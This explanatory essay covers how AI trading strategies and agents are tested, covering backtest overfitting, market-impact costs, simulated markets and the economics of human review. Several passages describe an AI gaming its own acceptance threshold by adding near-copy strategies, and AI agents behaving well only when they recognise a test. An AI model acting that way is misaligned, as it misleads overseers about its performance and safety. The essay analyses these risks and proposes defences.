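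In a sandbox, the AI receives live prices and news, but its orders go to a dummy exchange. After a month, the firm might discover that the AI confuses companies with similar names, but it would not learn what real buyers would pay for two million shares, because they never saw the orders.

None of these tests can include Monday's news. They measure how the AI behaves in general, whereas the analyst reviews a particular sale. A firm that relies on simulation therefore needs good test results to carry over to decisions the AI has not yet made.

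### The best of many worthless strategies

Investors often sum up a backtest with the Sharpe ratio. This is a strategy's average return above that of a risk-free asset, such as a government note, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that beats the risk-free asset by 6 per cent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 12 per cent, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

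A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its backtest will show a higher or lower ratio by luck. Suppose the backtest covers y years with q returns in each, all independent and with standard deviation σ. The average return has a standard error of σ/√(yq). Dividing the average by σ gives the Sharpe ratio for a single period, and multiplying by √q annualizes it, so the annual ratio has a standard error of 1/√y. Over five years, that is about 0.45, so a single strategy with no skill has only about one chance in 80 of showing a Sharpe ratio above 1.

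Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated what happens when a researcher tries N worthless strategies and keeps the best. If we measure each score in standard errors, it follows the standard normal distribution, and the chance that it falls below x is Φ(x). The chance that all N independent scores fall below x is Φ(x) multiplied by itself N times, so this is also the chance that the best score falls below x. For large N, the best score approximately follows a known curve, the Gumbel distribution. Let u be the level that one trial in N exceeds, and v the higher level that one trial in N × e exceeds, where e is about 2.718. The average best score is then u + γ(v − u), where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Written out in full, this is

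E = (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)).

Dividing E by √y turns it back into an annual Sharpe ratio. With 45 trials, u is 2.01 and v is 2.40, so E is 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40, or 2.24. With five years of data, √y is also 2.24, so the best of 45 worthless strategies has an expected annual Sharpe ratio of 1.00, as Bailey and colleagues report. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

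| Independent trials | Expected best Sharpe ratio on five years of data | Years of data needed to keep it down to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.73 | 14.9 |

Bailey and colleagues overstate the odds when they add that a researcher who tries more than 45 strategies is "almost guaranteed" to find one with a Sharpe ratio of 1. The best of 45 trials has an average Sharpe ratio of about 1, but a few very lucky results pull that average up, and the chance that at least one trial reaches 1 is about 44 per cent. The chance passes 95 per cent at about 235 trials.

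A good simulated result can easily mislead a buyer. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, imagines a typical sales pitch to a pension fund, with five years of simulated daily returns and a Sharpe ratio above 1. Unless the seller reveals how many strategies it tried, the fund cannot tell whether the result reflects skill or luck, since the strategy could be the best of a few hundred worthless ones.

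The danger grows when an AI does the searching. A person might need weeks to devise and test 45 strategies, but an AI agent can propose, test and revise strategies thousands of times before anyone sees a result. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026), GPT-4.1 devised 100 strategies for trading large American companies, using data from 2017 to 2021. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on that data, but only 0.18 on data from 2022 to 2025, which the search had never used. It earned 4.7 per cent over those last four years, while holding all the shares earned 40.8 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 searched more widely in the same experiment, but its best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 on the earlier data and lost money on the later data.

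### Adjusting for the size of the search

The simplest protection, and the one that exposed these strategies, is to set some years of data aside, design the strategy on the rest, and then test it once on the years set aside. If the researcher dislikes the result and tries again, the data she set aside become part of the search. After fifty attempts, a strategy can do well on those data by luck, just as it can on the original data.

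Another correction, the deflated Sharpe ratio, raises the threshold as the number of trials grows. It multiplies E by the standard deviation of all the scores in the search to estimate how well the best strategy would have done by luck. It then calculates the confidence that the winner beats that threshold. In Gençay's search the threshold was 1.21. The winner exceeded it by 0.48, or slightly more than one standard error, which gives a confidence of 86 per cent. Gençay required 95 per cent, so the strategy failed before anyone looked at the later data.

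Researchers can also estimate how often the winner of a search would do worse than the typical candidate on other data. They divide the history into 16 blocks, choose the best strategy on eight of them, see where it ranks on the other eight, and repeat this for every possible split. For the same search, the estimated chance that the winner would fall into the bottom half was only 1 per cent. But most of the candidates lost money, so a strategy could pass this test by ranking above them and still make no profit.

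*Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes several older corrections, including the Reality Check, which tests whether the best of a set of strategies really beats a benchmark. It adds that a strategy can pass all of them and still have a Sharpe ratio that varies with the backtesting software. The firm should at least run its test in two programs before it trusts a narrow pass.

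Every correction for the size of a search depends on the number of independent trials, and an AI's trials are rarely independent. In a later study, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), a hundred strategies from one search behaved like six to eight independent ones, because many were variations on the same idea. On five years of data, the highest annual Sharpe ratio expected among 100 worthless strategies is 1.13, but among seven it is 0.62. A firm may therefore reject a good strategy if it counts every variation as a separate trial, or accept a bad one if it counts too few.

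An AI could also lower the threshold its own strategies must pass. Suppose it has tried 50 strategies and adds one with an exactly average score. The standard deviation of the scores falls by about 1 per cent, while E rises by about a third of 1 per cent, so the threshold falls by about 0.7 per cent. The AI could add enough mediocre near-copies to bring the threshold below its best strategy's score. As defences, Gençay proposes setting a minimum for the standard deviation and never letting the threshold fall.

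With these corrections built in, Gençay ran 37 searches that had to pass the threshold, and the AI reported no acceptable strategy in 36 of them. It reported one in all 16 searches without a threshold. None of the groups produced strategies whose later results were clearly better than zero, so the threshold mainly stopped the AI from presenting lucky results as discoveries.

Testing a strategy properly takes time, however. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of fresh data before its result is two standard errors above zero. A strategy with a ratio of 4 needs three months, and some firms that make thousands of small trades a day may have enough evidence that soon. For slower strategies, simulation moves the delay from the morning of the sale to the years before launch, and a firm that tests properly starts trading long after a rival that trusts its first good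 backtest.

### How backtests compare with live results

The live results of strategies sold to investors give some idea of how much backtests overstate performance. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016) summarises a study by Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez of 215 such strategies, in which the median Sharpe ratio fell by 73 per cent between the backtest and live trading. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) examined 888 trading algorithms written on Quantopian, an online platform, and reported that an algorithm's Sharpe ratio in the backtest barely predicted its later performance.

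Overfitting is only one possible reason a strategy does worse after launch than in its backtest. Liu compared the results of 1,726 strategies from ten financial institutions before and after launch. Risk-adjusted annual returns fell by 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points. The backtested returns were high mostly because conditions had been good for a whole type of strategy, such as buying shares that have recently risen. Returns fell by over four percentage points more for strategies launched after the best conditions than for those launched after the worst. Similarly, a rule for selling shares could look effective because its backtest covers a long fall in the market, even if the firm tried no other rule.

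Liu's employer, an asset manager, supplied the data. The figures exclude trading costs and strategies that institutions tested but never launched, so the real gap may be larger.

Published tests of language models are often weaker than these commercial backtests. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 91 papers on the subject, and 75 of them included a trading test. Half of those tests deducted no trading costs. The median test covered 12 months, and only 9 per cent of the papers reported a result adjusted for multiple trials. The best of ten worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.57 over a single year. Zhang used language models to read the papers and sells research tools in this field, but published the data so that others can check the counts.

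Results with real money look much less impressive. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed thousands of agents in two systems over six months. Neither group showed any ability to predict the direction of prices, and one lost money and did worse than ordinary retail traders. The agents did not use the strategies in Zhang's papers, and users had chosen many of their settings, so these results don't measure how much any particular backtest overstated performance.

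### When the sale moves the price

Even a backtest done honestly uses prices from days when the firm did not make the trade. If a share closed at $50 one day last March, the backtest may assume that the firm could have sold two million shares at $50 without pushing the price down.

Researchers can add an estimate of how far the sale would lower the price. A common rule makes the cost per share proportional to the square root of the size of the order, and in one version the average price falls by

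σ × √(Q/V),

where σ is the share's typical daily movement, Q is the number of shares sold and V is the number that normally change hands in a day. Suppose the manufacturer's shares typically move by 2 per cent a day and eight million change hands. Selling two million would lower the average price by 2 per cent × √(2/8), or 1 per cent. That is 50 cents a share, or $1 million. Selling only one million would cost about $350,000, so a firm that halves its order saves almost two-thirds of the cost.

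The rule describes how the market has usually responded to one seller. If the rival's AI reads the same news and also sells two million shares that day, the two firms together sell four million. The average price then falls by 1.4 per cent, and our firm loses $1.4 million. A simulation that left out the rival would have predicted a loss of $1 million.

To include the rival, the firm needs a simulated market in which other traders see the price fall and decide what to do. The result then depends on how those traders make decisions.

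### Markets full of simulated traders

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, an article for the European Central Bank. In their game, several AI investors own shares in the same fund, and each decides independently whether to keep its shares or redeem them for cash. If too many redeem, the fund fails and those who stayed get nothing. The researchers varied the strength of the economy, which affects how likely the fund is to fail whatever the investors do.

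Two kinds of AI played the game. One used Q-learning, in which a program tries actions, records the reward from each, and gradually favours those with the best results. The other used language models, which read a description of the situation and reasoned about it.

The Q-learning investors all redeemed, even when the economy was so strong that the fund could have survived and they would have done better to stay. The researchers trace this to the "hot stove effect", named after a cat that burns itself once and avoids every stove from then on. Suppose staying pays 2 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, while redeeming always pays 1. Staying earns 1.8 on average. But if a program averages its old estimate of 1.8 with the latest result, a single failure cuts the estimate to 0.9. Redeeming now looks better, and a program that always picks the better-looking action will never stay long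 enough to correct its mistake. (These numbers are invented, and a real Q-learning program would occasionally try the other action.)

The language models never redeemed when the economy was strong. In middling conditions, some redeemed and others stayed, although the models were identical and had the same instructions. Economic theory allows for either everyone staying or everyone redeeming in those conditions, because it makes sense for each investor to do what the others do. Some models predicted that the others would stay, while some predicted that they would redeem. When the researchers gave each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, the models' predictions became more similar and they acted alike. The same information made no difference to the Q-learning investors.

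The game has only two actions and no human investors, so it cannot be used to forecast how often real funds will face such a rush. It does show that changing only the type of AI can change the result. The trading firm doesn't know what kind of AI its rivals use. The sale might look safe in a simulated market filled with language models but end in a collapse in one filled with Q-learning programs. Running both simulations would at least show the analyst how much the answer depends on an assumption she cannot check.

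The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and the Deutsche Bundesbank are building a more detailed version, *Project Logos* (2026). It will put language models in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. Researchers will study how the models interpret information, divide up their money and respond to constraints over time. According to BIS, they also want to learn what makes the models act alike, whether this worsens a crisis, and which interventions help. The project was still in progress in June 2026, with a report to follow, so it has no findings yet.

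Regulators can also ask real firms what they would do. Breeden said that the Bank of England has run stress exercises over several rounds, with firms responding as they learn what the others have done. Regulators then don't have to guess how rivals think, at least if firms answer truthfully and would do the same in a real crisis. A single trading firm cannot easily copy this, since its competitors have no reason to reveal their plans.

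### Models that know the past or notice the test

Language models create another problem for backtests because their training data may describe the period being tested. Text up to 2026, for example, could include reports that a company lost its largest customer in 2023 and that its shares then collapsed. If an engineer tells a model trained on those reports to trade as though it were early 2023, the model may sell at the right moment because the collapse was in its training data. Zhang found 51 papers whose test period might have overlapped with the model's training data, and in 50 of them the researchers had not controlled for this.

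Corrections for overfitting do not detect when a simulation gives a strategy future information. Gençay tested a strategy that was deliberately given each share's return a day in advance. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and got the highest possible score on the deflated Sharpe test, which adjusts for luck but not for advance information. It did even better on the later data, where it was still given the next day's returns.

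The firm could limit the simulation to data from after the model's training ended. But if training ended six months ago, a strategy would need an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 2.8 to be two standard errors above zero. By the time a strategy with a more ordinary ratio has enough data, the firm may have replaced the model.

A model may also act differently because it recognises a test. Breeden mentioned evidence from AISI that some models behave differently in testing and in real use, although she gave no figure for how often. In a related 2026 trading experiment, Gençay let the language model see how the search calculated its threshold. The share of near-copies among the model's strategies then increased or decreased, depending on whether the threshold could fall. This suggests that the model responded to the rules of its test, but not that it recognised a simulation or tried to deceive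 anyone.

A safety trial could be much less informative if the AI agent recognises it as a test. Suppose engineers run an agent through 1,000 independent sandbox trials and it never breaks a trading limit. They can be 95 per cent confident that it breaks the limit fewer than three times in 1,000. But if the agent recognises 900 of the trials as tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 100 are informative, and the engineers can rule out only a rate above about three in 100.

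Few of the systems that place orders today are likely to have this problem. FMSB knew of no generative AI in direct trading applications, and many trading models only turn recent prices and volumes into a forecast. Such a model cannot distinguish real orders from simulated ones. Engineers can replay a live day's data in the sandbox to check that the model makes the same forecasts.

An AI agent built on a language model has more evidence about whether it is in a simulation. It may read its instructions, the news and the history of its own orders, and notice that every order goes through instantly at the quoted price. Engineers can make the simulation more realistic by adding delays and partly filled orders. They could also let the agent trade a few hundred real shares, which would remove the difference between test and use, but such small trades would not show what happens when it sells two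 million.

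## What review costs in delay and attention

The trading firm cannot use simulation to check this morning's sale, so it still has to decide whether its AI should wait for the analyst. Waiting is worthwhile if the losses she prevents exceed her wages plus the profit the firm misses while she reviews the sale.

### When a check is worth the wait

Let p be the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the analyst catches, and L the firm's loss from acting on one. Each review then saves the firm p × c × L on average. It also costs w in wages, and the opportunity loses value while she works. If an opportunity is worth V at the start and decays exponentially, a delay of t costs the firm V(1 − e^(−t/τ)). Here τ is the decay time, in which the opportunity loses about 63 per cent of its value. Review pays if

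p × c × L > w + V(1 − e^(−t/τ)).

Suppose an opportunity is worth $10,000, before losses from errors, to a firm that acts at once. Two per cent of the AI's recommendations are wrong, and each error costs $200,000. A firm that never checks therefore loses $4,000 per recommendation on average and expects to earn $6,000. An analyst who reviews every recommendation catches 60 per cent of the errors, which saves an average of $2,400 per recommendation. Each review takes her ten minutes and costs $50 of her time.

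| Decay time | Value lost in ten minutes | Gain from review | Expected profit with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | $69 | $2,281 | $8,281 |
| One hour | $1,535 | $815 | $6,815 |
| Ten minutes | $6,321 | −$3,971 | $2,029 |
| One minute | nearly $10,000 | −$7,650 | −$1,650 |

With a decay time of one minute, the opportunity is worthless by the time the reviewer finishes, and the errors she misses still cost the firm $1,600 on average. If its rules require review, the firm should stay out of the trade and forgo the $6,000 that its rival expects to earn.

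Review lowers a firm's profit when the decay time is below about 37 minutes, but a firm that reviews anyway still makes a profit until the decay time falls to about five and a half minutes. Between those two points, it earns less than its rival. Like the careful firm in the two-firm game, it can survive if its owners accept a lower profit.

With the same figures, a quicker review would be worthwhile if it took less than about 27 per cent of the decay time. For an opportunity with a decay time of one minute, the analyst would have about 16 seconds to complete it.

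The rule leaves out the good recommendations that the analyst rejects. In the experiment with law-school questions, even the group that did best rejected about one right answer in ten. If she rejected good recommendations at the same rate when the decay time was an hour, she would cost the firm another $830 per recommendation, more than the $815 gain.

### Races that last microseconds

In parts of the stock market, no person could check a trade in time. When a share's price changes on one exchange, offers at the old price remain for a moment on others. Fast traders rush to accept these offers before the traders who made them can withdraw them, a practice economists call latency arbitrage.

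Such races are hard to measure because an order that arrives too late changes nothing in the list of offers, so ordinary market data do not record it. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, instead used the full record of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which the FCA obtained under its legal powers. The record covered shares in Britain's 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, and contained about 2.2 billion messages, including those telling traders that they were too late. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers in the same share, at the same price and almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

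Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The first successful message arrived an average of 79 microseconds (millionths of a second) before the first failed one. The median gap was 46 microseconds, and the most common gap was between five and ten microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the message that arrived first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

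The average race was worth only about £2, but races accounted for 22 per cent of trading in those shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the prizes total about £60 million a year in Britain. For the world's stock markets, they estimate about $5 billion, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from British data that are now eleven years old.

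A ten-minute human review takes more than seven million times as long as the average gap between the winning and losing traders. That gap doesn't measure how quickly the opportunity loses value, since the first trader takes the prize and the second gets nothing, however close the finish. But the difference is so large that a rough comparison is enough.

Human review would be impractical here even if the opportunities lasted all day. The sample had about 71,000 races daily, and spending ten minutes on each would take 12,000 hours. At $50 each, reviews would cost far more than the trades were worth. The possible loss on a single trade is also small. About a fifth of races showed a loss after one second, but among the largest companies only one race in a hundred lost more than about £23 after ten seconds. A firm can accept these losing trades if its profitable ones outnumber them. The serious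 danger is a fault that repeats across thousands of trades, which a person reviewing one trade at a time would struggle to notice.

These races do not force every investor to trade without review. Six firms won 82 per cent of them, yet many slower firms continued to trade in the same shares. The slower firms did lose money, because the fastest traders often took their outdated offers. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the cost at about £53 for every £1 million of trading outside the races. They think a change to the market's rules, such as frequent batch auctions, could remove it. At that rate, the trading firm's $100 million sale would cost about $5,300 more. Waiting ten minutes for its analyst could cost $1 million, so a rival that reacts to the same news within minutes is a much greater threat to the firm.

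### Investments that keep their value for months

Many investment decisions can wait much longer. *Alpha Decay* (Di Mascio, Lines and Naik, 2015) found that shares institutional investors bought earned positive alpha, the part of a return that market movements and other common risks do not explain. This alpha declined gradually over the twelve months after purchase.

Suppose an investor's advantage halves every four months. A ten-minute review would then cost about 40 cents of a $10,000 opportunity, and a week-long committee review would cost about $390. If the committee were likely to catch a serious error, almost any firm could afford to wait.

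The fund managers in the study also bought in small amounts for as long as the advantage lasted. Buying this way gives a reviewer more than one chance to intervene. If she finds on the third day that the AI confused two companies, the firm has bought only a small part of its intended holding and can stop.

Competition still mattered to these investors, but over months instead of minutes. Di Mascio and colleagues found that when more of them competed for the same information, they traded more aggressively and earned less alpha, but only in the first three to six months.

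Delay reduces the value of some investment decisions faster than others, even within one fund. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, tested 14 factors, or characteristics that investors use to choose shares. It built portfolios from each factor but delayed the purchases by one to 21 days. For some factors, a substantial delay had only a minor effect on returns relative to risk. Most of the others gave good results only if the investor acted quickly. A firm could therefore let its committee review decisions based on the factors least affected by delay and use faster checks for the rest.

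Waiting can also save money. *Dynamic Trading With Predictable Returns and Transactions Costs* (2013) explains that frequent trading is expensive, so investors have to weigh the fading value of a prediction against the cost of acting on it. An investor who would have spread a purchase over several weeks anyway loses almost nothing by having someone check it first.

AI may shorten these periods. Meng and Chen (2026) model a market in which more and more investors use AI systems that draw on the same data and make similar predictions. Their trades remove the mispricing that they hoped to profit from. In the model, an opportunity's half-life is

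ln 2/(θ + δ),

where θ is the rate at which the opportunity would fade anyway and δ is the extra decay that AI trading causes. The decay time is 1/(θ + δ). If θ is 0.01 a day and δ is zero, the decay time is 100 days. If AI trading raises δ to 0.09, it falls to ten days.

That would be a large change for the investor, but a ten-minute delay would still cost only about $7 of a $10,000 opportunity. The decay time would have to shrink almost 4,000-fold, from 100 days to 37 minutes, to reach the break-even point. Meng and Chen's model gives a reason to expect decay to speed up, but they did not measure how much it has sped up. Slow investors therefore have little evidence that competition will soon force them to give up review.

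### Cyber defence and military targeting

Defenders of computer systems are losing time much faster. They try to repair a disclosed flaw before attackers can exploit it. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cites the Zero Day Clock, on which cybersecurity researchers track the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first known exploit. The average fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025 and to a day in 2026. The researchers project that it will reach one minute by 2028, but that forecast is based on a short, steep trend.

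Part of the break-even rule also gives the chance that an attack arrives during a review. If attacks arrive at random and the average wait is τ, that chance is 1 − e^(−t/τ) for a review of length t. For a ten-minute review, it is 0.7 per cent if the average wait is one day and 15 per cent if it is one hour. The danger to most organisations is lower, because the first attack anywhere in the world will usually hit somebody else.

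However, a repair may wait hours or days before anyone starts reading it. The overloaded code reviewer in the earlier example took two days on average to return each change. If an attack comes after one day on average, there is an 86 per cent chance that it will come before a repair that is delayed by two days. Such an organisation would gain much more by shortening its queue than by abolishing the ten-minute check.

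A faulty repair can also do damage, such as by shutting down the system it was meant to protect. If engineers can undo the repair within minutes, L is small and they have little reason to delay, but they have a strong reason to read it first if it could disable equipment in a hospital. The article in The Cipher Brief distinguishes automatic repairs to an isolated system from strikes that kill people, because a mistaken strike cannot be reversed.

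Military targeting decisions vary in how long they can wait. A chance to hit a moving vehicle may last minutes, while a fixed building may remain a target for months. The Cipher Brief gives no figures for either, but it cites reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to generate lists of targets in Gaza. According to that reporting, operators were under extreme pressure to strike quickly and approved lists they had no time to verify.

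When reviewers approve everything, c is close to zero, and the delay brings no benefit to offset the harm it does. The article proposes either making the review genuine, by slowing the system or narrowing its task, or admitting that the machine is deciding and designing the controls accordingly. The break-even rule cannot show which option is better. Its L would have to include the lives of people who had no part in the decision, and a commander who counted only his own side's losses would conclude that review is seldom worth the delay.

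Reviewers can fail in the same way even when they aren't rushed. The article cites a 2025 ProPublica report that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain American government systems. To comply with Pentagon rules, Microsoft hired people in the United States to enter the engineers' changes. These "digital escorts" were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand the changes, so more time would not have made them much better at catching errors.

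### Paying people to look for rare mistakes

A reviewer with enough time and skill may still not check, because checking is tiring and, if the AI is nearly always right, she can approve everything and rarely be caught. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this problem grows as AI improves. Their human-AI contracting paradox is that an employer must pay more to keep people checking an AI that makes fewer mistakes. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises the paradox for managers.

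Suppose the firm cannot see how hard the analyst is working, so it pays her a bonus whenever a decision turns out to be right. Checking costs her effort that she values at $1, and she catches 80 per cent of errors when she checks. Her effort changes the result only if the AI has made a mistake and she catches it. It therefore raises her chance of earning the bonus by the error rate times 0.8, and the smallest bonus that makes checking worth her while is

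effort cost / (error rate × share caught).

The bonus must be at least $12.50 if the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, $125 if it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and $1,250 if it is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time. The firm also has to pay it almost every time, because nearly every decision turns out right whether or not the reviewer checks it.

At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the firm would spend about $1,250 per decision to obtain $1 worth of effort from the reviewer. Because it can't see her effort, review is worth buying only if an error costs more than about $1.6 million, compared with $1,250 if it could see her effort and pay her $1 for it. A firm might then sensibly stop reviewing decisions on which careful checking would have made everyone better off.

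According to Wharton's summary, managers can also respond by limiting their use of the AI, accepting its occasional failures, or even choosing a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert. Bastani and Cachon make a more attractive suggestion, which is to use AI that is recognisably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, but all its mistakes occur in an identifiable tenth of cases. The error rate in that tenth is 10 per cent, so the firm can offer the $12.50 bonus only for those cases.

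Another option is to pay the analyst only for errors she finds. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the firm could offer $1,250 per error. She would find one in every 1,250 decisions on average, so the expected cost would fall to $1 per decision. But she might work for months between payments, which few people would accept without a salary as well. She would also have a reason to reject sound recommendations in the hope that some turned out badly. Share prices often move by chance, so the firm could easily end up paying her for lucky rejections.

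Better AI could raise pay in finance. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, model investment projects in which people and AI do different parts of the work. As the AI improves, a project becomes more likely to succeed even if the worker makes no effort, so the employer has to offer the worker more to make effort worthwhile. In this model, AI can also raise demand for finance workers.

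In these models, money is the only reason to work hard. An analyst may also check the AI's work because she takes pride in her job or fears being fired if she misses something. According to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone will not sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. The experimental evidence on financial incentives is mixed. A larger bonus made people more careful in the maze study, but higher stakes led people in another study to accept more bad advice.

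### Errors planted on purpose

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows why it does not work to check a random sample of the analyst's decisions and pay her according to the results. If the AI is right 999 times in 1,000, nearly every decision in the sample will be right even if she did nothing. If the firm checks 5 per cent of her decisions, the bonus on each checked decision must be $25,000 to give her the same incentive as before, so the average cost per decision is still about $1,250.

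Yin and colleagues prove a more general result for an employee who cares only about her expected earnings. If her pay rises linearly with the number of right answers, the expected payment needed to maintain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More complicated schemes, such as a large prize for a perfect month, might make the payment grow more slowly, but it still grows without limit as p approaches zero under any scheme that rewards only the accuracy of the final answers.

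Their solution is to plant errors. The firm deliberately shows the analyst a wrong recommendation in a small share of cases, which Yin and colleagues call sentinel tasks, and pays her a bonus for each one she corrects. Her chance of earning the bonus now depends on how many errors the firm plants, however rare the AI's own errors are. If it plants them in 5 per cent of cases and she catches 80 per cent, the smallest sufficient bonus is

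$1 / (0.05 × 0.8) = $25.

The firm pays this in only 4 per cent of cases, so the average cost is $1 per decision, plus the expense of preparing the planted errors. Since the analyst doesn't know which cases contain one, she has to check every case.

The firm can make these errors in two ways. It can alter one of the AI's answers, which is easy to repeat, but the altered answer has to resemble a mistake the AI might make. Or it can reuse a past AI mistake that somebody corrected. Yin and colleagues prefer the second for realism, because the analyst sees a real AI error and should be unable to recognise it without checking the answer. But reusing mistakes requires a supply of them, so they suggest mixing the two methods.

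Reusing old mistakes as tests would be difficult at a trading firm, because the analyst could recognize them by their outdated prices or news. The firm could instead pair a recommendation about one company with today's news about another. It would also need an automatic block to stop any planted order she approved by mistake from reaching the market.

The firm could also use planted errors to estimate what share of mistakes she catches, which it needs for the break-even rule and can hardly measure otherwise. If she corrected 120 out of 200 planted errors, the firm could estimate her rate at 60 per cent, give or take about seven percentage points. If it planted errors in 5 per cent of recommendations, it would need 4,000 recommendations to include 200 errors. A firm that makes a few large decisions a year would wait a very long time for a useful estimate.

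Yin and colleagues' model assumes that people never spoil a correct answer, so it leaves out a weakness of the method. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the firm plants errors in one case in 20, about 98 per cent of the errors the analyst meets will be planted. She may become so suspicious that she rejects more good recommendations. The firm could cut her bonus for each such rejection, but it would have to know which rejections were wrong.

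Yin and colleagues used data from an election survey and a study of proteins to calculate how cheaply they could get an accurate estimate by planting errors and choosing cases carefully. Their method cut the necessary budget by about 80 per cent for the survey and 70 per cent for the protein study. But they assumed a formula for how people's effort responds to pay, so the experiments don't establish how real reviewers would behave, and the savings depend on people behaving as the formula predicts.

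### When employees prefer not to check

The analyst reviews an AI that her firm has already chosen to use. Many employees can decide for themselves whether to use AI at all, which gives them another way to avoid the effort of checking. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), an employee can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. She chooses the best option for herself, given the effort and what she gains or loses from the outcome. Her employer also cares about the outcome, but attaches different values to success, failure and her effort.

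Because of this difference, an employee can make a sensible choice that harms her employer. Huang and colleagues use illustrative values in which she succeeds at 75 per cent of tasks by hand and the AI succeeds at 65 per cent. Success is worth 8 to her and 14 to her employer, while failure loses her 6 and her employer 12. Suppose the effort of working by hand also takes 1.3 from her. She then averages 3.2 by working by hand and 3.1 by handing the task over without checking, so she works by hand if she is bad at spotting the AI's errors.

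At a certain point, becoming slightly better at spotting the AI's errors leads her to hand it every task. She then checks its work lightly, catches about 18 per cent of its errors, and redoes those tasks herself. Her own payoff hardly changes, but her success rate falls from 75 to about 70 per cent. Her employer's payoff falls from 7.1 to 5.9, because the employer gives her effort only three-tenths of the weight she does and so gains little from the effort she saves.

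In the same example, a much better checker, who catches 82 per cent of the AI's errors, succeeds at about 87 per cent of tasks and raises her employer's payoff to 10.3. AI therefore widens the gap between good and poor checkers, even though both behave rationally and judge the AI accurately.

The abrupt change from working by hand to delegating everything could surprise an employer. A firm might see no loss of quality for months, then a sharp one after a small improvement in its AI or its training. Huang and colleagues show that improving the AI can reduce an employee's value to the firm. Their result comes from a model, so it shows how such a fall could happen but not how often it does.

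### The reviewer's share of the bill

Firms also have to decide whether they can afford reviewers' wages. In a Business Times article, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the software company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey figure that human oversight makes up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running cost of a bank's AI customer-service agent. He uses it to argue that banks should reserve human approval for riskier decisions.

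That figure, originally from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), covers only variable costs, which rise with the number of tasks the agent performs. It leaves out fixed costs such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. The other large variable cost is tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, at 20 to 25 per cent. McKinsey adds that tokens can matter much more in other work, such as writing code. McKinsey advises companies on using AI, and it does not explain how it calculated these shares.

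For another banking task, enrolling new customers, McKinsey expects specialists to review 10 to 20 per cent of the agent's runs. Suppose the two tasks have similar costs and people review 15 per cent of runs. One review would then cost about 20 times as much as the tokens for one run, and reviewing every run would make the variable cost about five times as high. A bank that requires approval of every action would therefore spend far more on oversight than in McKinsey's estimate, where oversight is already a large share of the cost.

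The bank could still be much better off than before it used AI. McKinsey estimates that agents, with people overseeing them, can reduce the cost of enrolling a customer from $50–$150 to $10–$30. Suppose the cost falls from $100 to $20, and nearly three-quarters of that $20 is oversight. A rival with no oversight would spend between $5 and $6, about $14 less per customer, but both banks would have saved at least $80. Whether $14 is enough to drive the careful bank out of business depends on how readily customers switch banks for a slightly better price, and on how much the rival's mistakes cost it.

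Oversight's share of the total cost could also fall if spending on tokens rises. According to CNA's *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says*, a McKinsey report from November warns that banks' spending on tokens could easily reach 20 per cent of their total labour costs, partly because agents use many tokens to communicate with each other. If token costs doubled in the customer-service example, oversight would fall from about 73 to 59 per cent of the total, even though the bank would pay its reviewers the same amount.

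The size of each transaction matters more than that share. In the same McKinsey report, 72 per cent of banking customers who use AI would let a bank's agent carry out a financial task, but would cap what it could approve alone at $500. If 2 per cent of such payments were wrong and a reviewer caught 60 per cent of the errors, the analyst's $50 review would save at most $6 on a $500 payment and up to $600 on a $50,000 payment.

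## Who bears the loss when an unreviewed decision goes wrong

A mistaken $50,000 payment costs a bank $50,000 only if the bank has to refund the customer. If the customer bears the loss, the bank gains almost nothing by paying an analyst $50 to prevent the mistake.

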